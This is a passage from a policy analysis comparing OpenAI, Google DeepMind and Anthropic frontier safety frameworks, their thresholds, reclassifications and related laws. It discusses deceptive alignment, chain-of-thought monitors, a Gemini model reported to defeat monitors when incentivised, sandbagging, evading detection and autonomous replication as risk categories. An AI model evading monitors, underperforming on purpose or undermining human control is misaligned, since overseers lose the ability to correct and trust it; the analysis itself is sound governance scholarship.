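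OpenAI does guarantee a procedure. It would plainly break its own rules by releasing a High model without a safeguards report, but if it released the model with a report that outside experts considered weak, they would have trouble proving a violation.

### Google DeepMind

For misuse, Google DeepMind requires safeguards only before it releases a model outside the company. A model at the Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons needs a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk left after measures such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks. An internal governance body must judge that risk acceptable. At a Critical Capability Level, staff must add a safety case, a structured argument that the risk of severe harm has fallen to an acceptable level. Google promises a "proportionate" process for the lower level, but apart from omitting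 the safety case, it doesn't specify how much lighter that process will be.

Google exempts employees' use from these misuse safeguards because it believes background checks and access restrictions already deal with insiders. It can also give a model to a small group of trusted testers without first doing the full capability assessment, provided it would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached one of Google's capability levels.

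The rules are stricter for misalignment and AI research automation, because a model that sabotages its developer could do so before any outsider has used it. Google's rules therefore also cover "high-risk internal deployments", in which employees use a model for work such as building security systems or automating AI research. When a model reaches the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness, Google periodically assesses the risk from such use. It may accept the risk without further safeguards if the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. At the Critical Capability Levels for AI research, staff need an approved safety case before high-risk internal use as well as before release.

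Google also recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels protect against better-equipped thieves. Google recommends slightly more than level 2 for models that reach a misuse threshold, level 3 for those that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. Google makes further development depend only on adequate security, whereas OpenAI requires development to halt until the company has specified new safeguards.

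### Anthropic

Since February 2026, Anthropic has divided its policy into what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It lists both for each of its four thresholds, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for the industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the industry standard. For new weapons, the plans and recommendations differ. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or cause a catastrophe by stealing it, which would probably require security close to RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify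 the most worrying routes to new weapons, and advise policymakers on those routes.

The gap between what Anthropic thinks developers should have to do and what it plans to do itself is widest for automated research. It thinks a developer should have to show that using or stealing the model would not make any team significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. This should also hold for the developer's own employees, including its chief executive. But Anthropic's plan for itself consists mostly of projects. It will fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, and assess how its models tend to behave. It also planned to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them.

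Outsiders can at least see whether Anthropic has reported a project as finished. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic had built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is useful progress, but finding more jailbreaks than bounty hunters doesn't show that a state's experts couldn't find others. Anthropic also describes such goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

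Anthropic does commit to producing Risk Reports, which cover every model it has released and any internal model it judges to pose significant additional risk, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. When the policy requires external review, the reviewer has no financial interest in Anthropic and receives a nearly unredacted copy, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. These details come from the April 2026 version of the policy. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists later changes to two of the thresholds and to the rules on redaction and review.

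| Developer and class | What the developer has to do | Before release or in internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Research Category | Study the risk and review it periodically | No safeguards for the category alone |
| OpenAI, High | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Security during development; for cybersecurity, safeguards for large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Sufficient safeguards during development | Halt until a Critical standard is specified |
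| Google DeepMind, weapons TCL | Residual risk assessment | Adequate security only |
| Google DeepMind, stealth TCL | Periodic residual risk assessment | Covers high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind, misuse CCLs | Residual risk assessment and safety case | Security only |
| Google DeepMind, AI research CCLs | Residual risk assessment and safety case | Covers high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic, company plan | Maintain or extend protections, pursue safety projects, publish Risk Reports | Reports cover some internal models |
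| Anthropic, industry recommendation | Make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Covers insiders and internal models, but Anthropic doesn't commit to it alone |

### Safeguards left for later

All three developers leave many of the safeguards for the most dangerous models unspecified. OpenAI described High safeguards in some detail in 2025 but left the Critical standard for later. Google says it may decide on specific safeguards only once a model reaches a capability level. Anthropic never wrote a full set of ASL-4 safeguards, and it no longer defines future protections by lists of controls because it found such lists "overly rigid".

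Some developers don't specify safeguards in advance because, they argue, nobody can know which ones will be right for a system that doesn't exist yet. Google says it can't always anticipate what models beyond the current frontier will need, and that its choice should take into account the threats at the time. This argument is partly right. A developer writing in 2023 might have required a filter that checks each message separately, which an attacker could later have evaded by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. A detailed list can also commit a company to spending money on a measure that no longer works.

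The objection is that the promise is vaguest for the risks that would do the most harm. A company that writes the standard after building the model will be tempted to choose one the model can already meet, because it knows which safeguards it can manage, has spent a great deal on the model, and may have a competitor about to release something similar.

This objection needs some qualification for OpenAI, whose halt in development is the strictest step in any of the three frameworks. But OpenAI itself writes the standard for resuming, and it doesn't promise that anyone outside the company will approve that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached that level, although it had already paused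 Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Anthropic has described in some detail what a developer should be able to show before it builds models that automate research, but it hasn't promised to wait until it can show this itself. OpenAI has promised to wait, but it hasn't specified what conditions would have to be met before it went ahead.

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by specifying results instead of methods. It can't know in 2026 which filter will work in 2028, but it can promise to give independent testers a set number of months to try to break the safeguards, and not to resume work if they succeed. Anthropic's industry recommendations come close to this, since they describe which attackers the safeguards should stop and leave the methods open.

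### When a competitor is less careful

Each developer's framework also lets it do less if other companies are doing less. This exception is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable protections. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge the change to its safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

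Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a competitor's stop 50 percent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 60 percent and still be more protective than the competitor. The effect on overall risk would depend on the attackers. Those who compare products would already be using the competitor's model, so OpenAI's change would make little difference to them. But for attackers who know only ChatGPT, 40 attempts in 100 would succeed instead of one.

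The requirement to remain more protective prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful competitor, but OpenAI's minimum still depends on what that competitor does. The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition, since it would give critics a dated decision to examine. But the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to those judgements.

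Google sets no such conditions on its comparison with other public models, and it doesn't promise to announce when it has relied on a competitor's weak safeguards. It doesn't use this comparison when judging safeguards for AI research automation. For any type of risk, however, it can accept security below its recommended level if that security matches the protection on similar models.

Google can also accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Open models have real benefits, such as letting outside researchers study them, but this decision is much harder to reverse than the others, because a company can replace a weak filter but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Google doesn't say how it would compare the benefits with a small chance of severe harm, or whether anyone outside the company would have to agree.

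Anthropic must explain more when it relies on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add. If it considers industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the total.

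### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic has loosened its commitments the most. Under its earlier policy, it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with ones that depend on what its competitors do.

Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may end the delay early if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as necessary to match their safeguards. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic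 could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Competition creates the most pressure to skip safeguards in such a race. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but doesn't commit to it.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that pauses also can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. When it changed the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

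This argument depends on how a careful developer affects other developers. Suppose a careless developer's models carry a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A careful developer that stays in the race adds about 1 percentage point of its own, but its research and influence reduce the careless developer's risk to 8 percent. The total is then about 9 percent, so staying is better than leaving. But if its presence also makes the careless developer hurry, and that developer's risk returns to 10 percent, the total is about 11 percent and leaving would have been better.

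In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, since they have to compete with it for staff and customers, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. He believes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. We can see from that record which practices competitors copied, but not how fast they would have moved without Anthropic.

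Some critics object to the loss of the promise itself. In a list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included that loss among the Anthropic actions he found hard to reconcile with the company's stated mission. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting California's AI law and delaying its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a commitment is supposed to protect the public even if a company's intentions or leaders change.

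In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) rejects Amodei's view that pausing is "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that their offer of a joint slowdown is serious, and then try to negotiate one. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. They also treat AI risk as a collective problem, but think a pause could help solve it.

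In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Amodei says in a passage of the essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He calls this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone without first establishing that it has a large lead, but not that Anthropic could sustain a delay of a year, which the old commitment might have required.

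### What the law adds

Legislators have defined the risks that developers must cover to include harms that have not yet occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or very large losses in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A harm without precedent can be foreseeable, but its risk must be more than merely conceivable to count as material.

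New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The definition covered harm from weapons and from model conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. New York's definition also described the kind of harm a developer must guard against, whether or not such harm had ever happened.

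The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance requires them to always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A slow loss of human control over institutions would be hard to fit into California's single-incident definition, but it might count as an effect on society as a whole under the European one if a developer or regulator could tie it to the capabilities of particular models.

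None of these definitions includes OpenAI's requirement that the capability be measurable. A company can therefore have a legal duty to assess a risk that it considers too poorly understood to set its own threshold for.

The laws also make some promises enforceable. A large developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. But the developer still writes most of the framework, including the safeguards, and the fine is small compared with a leading company's revenue.

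This gives companies a reason to keep their legal duties in a separate document. When it announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps legal definitions in a separate compliance framework. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first to do this, and that its compliance document contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company.

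Keeping a safety policy separate from legal commitments lets a company experiment with ambitious promises without making every sentence a legal duty. But regulators may be unable to enforce the strictest of those promises, such as OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, because it is in the *Preparedness Framework*.

### "Research" in one document, covered in another

Every risk that OpenAI puts in a Research Category corresponds at least partly to a risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The table shows where each one appears, along with self-improvement and persuasion for comparison. The framework has three tiers of increasing capability.

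| Risk | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Covered with other weapons, but the upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats |
| Long-range autonomy | Research Category | Under loss of control; long periods of independent operation at Tier 3 |
| Autonomous replication | Research Category | Under loss of control; acquiring resources despite countermeasures at Tier 3 |
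| Sandbagging | Research Category | Under loss of control; deliberate underperformance when instructed at Tier 1 |
| Undermining safeguards | Research Category | Under loss of control; evading detection at Tier 2 |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | Under loss of control |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Covered, without defined capability tiers |

Even for a risk labeled "Research Category," the governance document requires OpenAI to record, before a release, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI also won't deploy a model whose risk is too high until it has added enough safeguards. These duties apply mainly to models it releases, but also to some internal use when a model might get around oversight.

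A year after removing persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed election interference and influence operations among its systemic risks. It wrote the later document to satisfy the law, so the listing didn't require new evidence about manipulation.

Coverage can still be limited, because OpenAI's approach to manipulation and most loss-of-control risks remains exploratory, and the company itself decides how much residual risk is acceptable.

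## How risks and thresholds have been reclassified

Developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic put four versions of its policy into effect between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Any revision can move a risk into a stricter or looser class, and the reason matters to other developers. If a company tightens a class because a model did something alarming in a test, they should check their own models, but a change made only to satisfy a new law gives them no new information about the danger.

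### Misalignment at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a domain for autonomy but no separate one for misalignment. Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain in February 2025, explaining in a footnote that a new section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk. Based on its threat models, it expected ordinary safeguards at release and a fairly basic level of security to be enough to deal with people misusing autonomous models.

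The new section covered deceptive alignment, which Google defined as AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Google said it did "not express any opinion here about how likely" this was and only wanted to prepare for it. It set two Critical Capability Levels, both based on instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches Level 1 when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google's safeguard for Level 1 was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model reaches Level 2 when Google can't rule out such undermining even with the monitor running. Google had no safeguard for Level 2 and listed developing one as future work.

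In September 2025, Google DeepMind kept both definitions but now called the levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only". For the other risks, it set acceptance criteria, which are the conditions for going ahead with a model that has reached a level. It set none for misalignment. It also called monitoring "one possible mitigation", after describing it in February as "an effective mitigation". Google left misalignment off its list of areas where severe risks seemed most likely because its approach to misalignment was exploratory. In November, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still listed misalignment separately from the four main domains.

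In April 2026, Google DeepMind turned Level 1 into the Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. It kept almost the same wording but added duties, mainly periodic risk assessments.

| Version | Class | Google's wording | What happens at the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Critical level in an exploratory section | Monitoring is "an effective mitigation" | Automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments |
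| September 2025 | Critical level, exploratory | "intended for illustration only" | Monitoring "may be applied"; no acceptance criteria |
| April 2026 | Tracked level, no longer exploratory | "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Periodic risk assessments, and safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |

Google now gives this capability a lower classification than it did in 2025 but attaches more duties to it. Google reserves critical levels for severe harm and tracked levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". The critical level of September 2025 required nothing, while the tracked level of April 2026 requires assessments, so comparing only the labels would wrongly suggest that Google had relaxed its requirements. It is a little hard to see how a model could significantly undermine human control without risking severe harm. Google seems to think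 that misalignment risks may begin at the tracked level and reach a severe scale only at the higher levels.

When Google merged misalignment with AI research automation, it dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. Both critical levels in the merged domain concern models that speed up or automate AI research, so a model that could hide its plans from a monitor but couldn't do either of these would not reach them.

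Google cited no evidence for the April change. Its changelog records the merger and the new process but no test result or incident. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, presumed that Google merged the two domains because they have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. The reviewer also noted that this was the only version Google had published without a press release. The law may have influenced the change, since the European code of practice requires developers to assess loss of control, but Google didn't give that as a reason.

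The GovAI reviewer, who was not writing on GovAI's behalf, thought the update improved the framework overall. Tracked levels make Google deal with risks before they become severe, which the reviewer called good practice and recommended to other companies. The reviewer also tentatively welcomed Google's decision not to write a separate compliance document of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic have written.

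The reviewer mostly criticized vagueness. They considered the stealth level arguably the most important tracked level to get right, but called its definition "notably vague" because Google doesn't say which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google doesn't explain what separates significant harm from severe harm, although for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that is the only difference between the tracked and critical levels. Google also says little about when outside experts would be involved or who inside the company can block a release.

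### The stealth level meets a model

Google released its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, about six months after it created the stealth level. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's summary, where Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds: the critical levels for cyberattacks and for weapons, and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google added safeguards in response, including a platform for monitoring AI agents.

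The wording of that finding supports the GovAI reviewer's complaint. In effect, Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the point at which Google couldn't rule out a loss of control. By Google's own definition, a model is already at that level if the tests don't rule out a loss of control. Google may mean that its tests still rule it out, but by a shrinking margin. That would be reasonable to report, but the definition doesn't set a minimum margin.

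Argon also comes close to having an ability that the merger left without its own threshold. According to Mowshowitz, people can read Argon's chain of thought by default, but the model can often defeat a monitor when it has an incentive to, although it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Level 2 described this kind of ability. The research levels were apparently some way off. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google did assess how far it can rely on Argon's written reasoning, but the April framework has no threshold at which a bad result would require a specific response.

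Google put misalignment in the stricter class before evidence about a model near the level was published. A precautionary threshold should come before such evidence, so the April change is not in itself a sign that Google had just discovered something.

### Google's vanishing numbers

The September 2025 version also reworded several other thresholds in ways that made them harder for outsiders to check. In February 2025, Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI progress. One of its two cyber thresholds covered models that cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024, and the other covered models that drastically reduced the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations.

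By September, Google DeepMind had replaced "e.g. 2x" with an acceleration from "historical rates", and both cyber thresholds with a single one based on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that made serious attacks twelve times cheaper would have crossed the February threshold on that fact alone. Under the September wording, Google would also have to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

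The newer wording has some merit, because cheaper attacks matter only if they lead to more harm, and defenders may get better tools at the same time. But an outside tester could at least try to measure a tenfold drop in cost, whereas the estimate of harm depends on judgements Google makes internally.

Google made a smaller edit to the research threshold that may matter more. In February, a model qualified if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in substantially faster progress. In September, Google deleted "can or", so a model that could cause this acceleration but had not yet been used to do so no longer qualified.

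### Persuasion and nuclear risk at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion and moved autonomy to the research class. It also separated nuclear and radiological threats from chemical and biological ones and moved them to the research class. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o3 and o4-mini, the first models launched under the new version, below High in each of the three Tracked Categories.

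OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its framework because the risk fit poorly with its new criteria and needed a response from society. Both reasons concern what a framework is for. OpenAI didn't argue that models had turned out to be less persuasive than it feared, and no new finding about persuasion seems to have prompted the removal.

Google moved the other way. Its February 2025 framework had no domain for manipulation, but it added one in September, five months after OpenAI removed manipulation from its own framework. Google called the new domain's critical level exploratory. Both companies had access to the same published research on persuasion, so their different rules for including a risk probably explain their opposite decisions better than the evidence does. Google doesn't require a risk to meet OpenAI's list of criteria. OpenAI then brought manipulation back in its May 2026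 compliance document because the law requires it.

Better evidence about the capability came the following month. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

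The donation result is the more informative of the two for a safety framework, because people can say in a survey that an argument moved them and then do nothing about it, whereas a donor has given up money. Google's threshold concerns whether a model can change behaviour as well as beliefs, and this result is evidence that current systems can do both, at least when the stakes for the listener are modest. The result is also much harder to dismiss because the systems were compared with experts rather than with a leaflet.

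But these results are about capability, and they don't cover most of what would have to happen for that capability to cause severe harm. Suppose a canvasser wins over one voter in 100 conversations and a chatbot wins over three. A campaign that needs 30,000 more votes would then need a million people to talk to its chatbot. A single canvasser who manages 20 conversations a day would take about 137 years to hold that many, so the chatbot's advantage comes mostly from volume, not from its greater skill. A comparison with canvassers can't show whether a million voters would agree to the conversation, or whether the other side's chatbot would win as many of them back. Even a stolen election would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition only if it led to mass casualties or enormous economic damage.

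The June results make it harder to exclude persuasion on the grounds that nobody can measure the risk, or that AI adds little to what skilled people could already do. But they don't show that OpenAI was wrong to say persuasion fails its criteria, if the criterion it had in mind was severity.

Google's exploratory label for manipulation hasn't led to less testing. In the Argon report, Google gives about eleven pages to assessing the model against the critical level for manipulation, compared with about five for weapons and two for cyberattacks. Manipulation was not among the three thresholds Google said it couldn't rule out approaching.

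OpenAI's main reason for no longer tracking nuclear threats is that much of the expertise is secret. This was also true in 2023, when OpenAI did track them. Since then, OpenAI had changed its rule for which risks to track, and the rule now required a test that measures the potential for harm.

This makes it hard to return the risk to its earlier category based on evidence. If a government laboratory found that a model gives real help with a weapon design, the finding would probably be classified too. OpenAI could act on it only if the government shared it, and the public might never learn why the category had changed.

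### ASL-4, the level that Anthropic never finished

Anthropic's 2023 announcement included a diagram of its AI Safety Levels that labelled ASL-4 and higher levels "speculative". Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because it thought systems at that level were too far from existing ones. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next level would always be set out in advance.

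In March 2025, about two months before it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic updated its policy to clarify which capabilities would require more than ASL-3 protections. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two, with one for models that could fully automate entry-level research and one for models that could dramatically accelerate progress.

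Whether Anthropic kept its promise depends on what "define" means. By the time it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had described capabilities that would take a model beyond that level, but it hadn't written out the full protections that such a model would need. In the original design, a level was supposed to specify both when staff should act and what they should do. As Williams and Freund explain, the ASLs were the required safeguards themselves. On that reading, defining a level includes specifying its safeguards, so Anthropic kept only half of its promise.

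Leaving the ASL-4 safeguards undefined did no harm as long as models were clearly below the threshold. To rule out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic only needed to know which capabilities would trigger it. It would have needed the safeguards once a model crossed the threshold or came so close that staff couldn't tell whether it had. Version 2.1 also made a more general commitment to re-evaluate the capability thresholds whenever the company moved to a new set of safeguards. That is useful, but Anthropic could meet this commitment without specifying what the next level requires.

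Anthropic slightly weakened its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, the same month it first used the standard. Until then, its policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote, but it narrowed the range of attackers the protections had to keep out.

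In the February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework, Anthropic dropped its plan to add higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It kept its ASL-3 protections and put some notes on ASLs in an appendix. The dangers that ASL-4 was meant to cover now fall mostly under the thresholds for new weapons and automated research, for which Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

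If a level requires two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, an auditor can check whether they do, but competent auditors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. Anthropic changed its approach because it had found lists of controls too rigid, not because it had found that the systems above ASL-3 had become less dangerous or less likely.

The risks had, if anything, become more likely. In March 2025, Anthropic listed the dramatic acceleration of AI progress among the capabilities it placed beyond ASL-3. Twenty months later, it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, which includes such an acceleration.

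The wording of that threshold had changed, so the two statements aren't strictly comparable. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and others doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the second. That threshold is harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast are still limited by the same computing power. Anthropic said the clarification didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, but anyone using the other reading would have expected the threshold to be reached earlier.

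### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic has changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons more than once. The March 2025 version defined the threshold by the attacker, a state program with moderate resources. After the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated help with known weapons from help with new ones, so the upper threshold was defined by the weapon. Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons again in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, saying the change was "to better track the threat model of concern".

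Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

Under the 2025 policy, describing a model as significant help to well-resourced attackers would have raised the question of whether it crossed the threshold, because that sounds much like substantial help for a state program. The 2026 threshold is narrower. A model doesn't cross it just by making experts faster at producing a known agent, however much time it saves them. Anthropic had already dropped the 2025 wording in February, so this comparison can't show how the May revision affected the verdict on Mythos 5.

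The date of a revision doesn't show why it was made, either. Staff are especially likely to notice that a threshold doesn't capture what it was meant to when they are about to apply it, so we would expect people who take the threshold seriously to revise it shortly before a decision. But a revision at that point also has the largest effect on the result, whatever the reason for it.

Rewording a threshold to match the danger more closely can change the verdict on a model even if the model stays the same. Suppose making a new weapon takes ten steps, and the old threshold covers any model that substantially helps with at least half of them. Experts then conclude that seven of the steps are routine for any competent laboratory and that only the other three are real obstacles. The company rewrites the threshold to cover help with those three. A model that helps substantially with the seven routine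 steps but not with the other three would cross the old threshold but not the new one.

An outsider who sees only the second verdict can't tell this from the company making the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic published version 3.3 with a redline, a copy of the policy with the changes marked, so anyone can compare the two wordings. But applying them to Mythos 5 requires the test results, most of which only the company has. The simplest remedy would be for developers to report the verdict under both versions when they revise a threshold shortly before using it. Matching verdicts would show that the revision made no difference for that model. If the verdicts differ, the developer can explain why the new wording is better, and outside biologists can say whether they find the explanation convincing.

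Anthropic returned to the subject in its August Risk Report, which included a section on the updated threshold. Its later verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 is also easier to assess, because it rested on specific weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Such findings remain useful when a threshold's wording changes, since critics can ask whether the same weaknesses would also have kept the model below the old threshold.

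## OpenAI's long-range autonomy category, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's Research Categories don't normally require safeguards of their own. Long-range autonomy is unusual because OpenAI also mentioned it when describing a risk in a different category, cybersecurity. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, and critics accused the company of skipping a required safeguard. Whether it had done so depended partly on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI had no reliable way to measure.

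### The split of "model autonomy"

In April 2025, OpenAI split Model Autonomy, which had been a single tracked category, into three. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category and made long-range autonomy and autonomous replication research categories. OpenAI said that self-improvement needed different tests and posed a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to follow. It considered the threat models for the other two categories immature, but said that these categories "could qualify in the future" for tracking.

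OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as carrying out a long series of actions "without being directed by a human", including tricking people when an attack requires it. The definition doesn't specify how long the model must keep going or what test result would show that it can.

OpenAI mentioned the category again in its table of thresholds, in the row for High cybersecurity capability. It listed the risk that models able to get past monitoring or sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". For large-scale internal deployment, it required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2)".

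OpenAI also listed a "potential response" for long-range autonomy itself. It would "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if a model had "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". As the category matured, OpenAI would decide how it should affect internal and external deployment.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the February dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach the warning score on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI wasn't certain that this made the model High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

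Five days later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a High model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. If the accusation is true, OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

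OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated the second. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

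Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor changed the plan before the release. California's Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only afterwards and couldn't block harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, and it didn't argue that it had adequate safeguards. If the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had probably not met it.

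### What the wording supports

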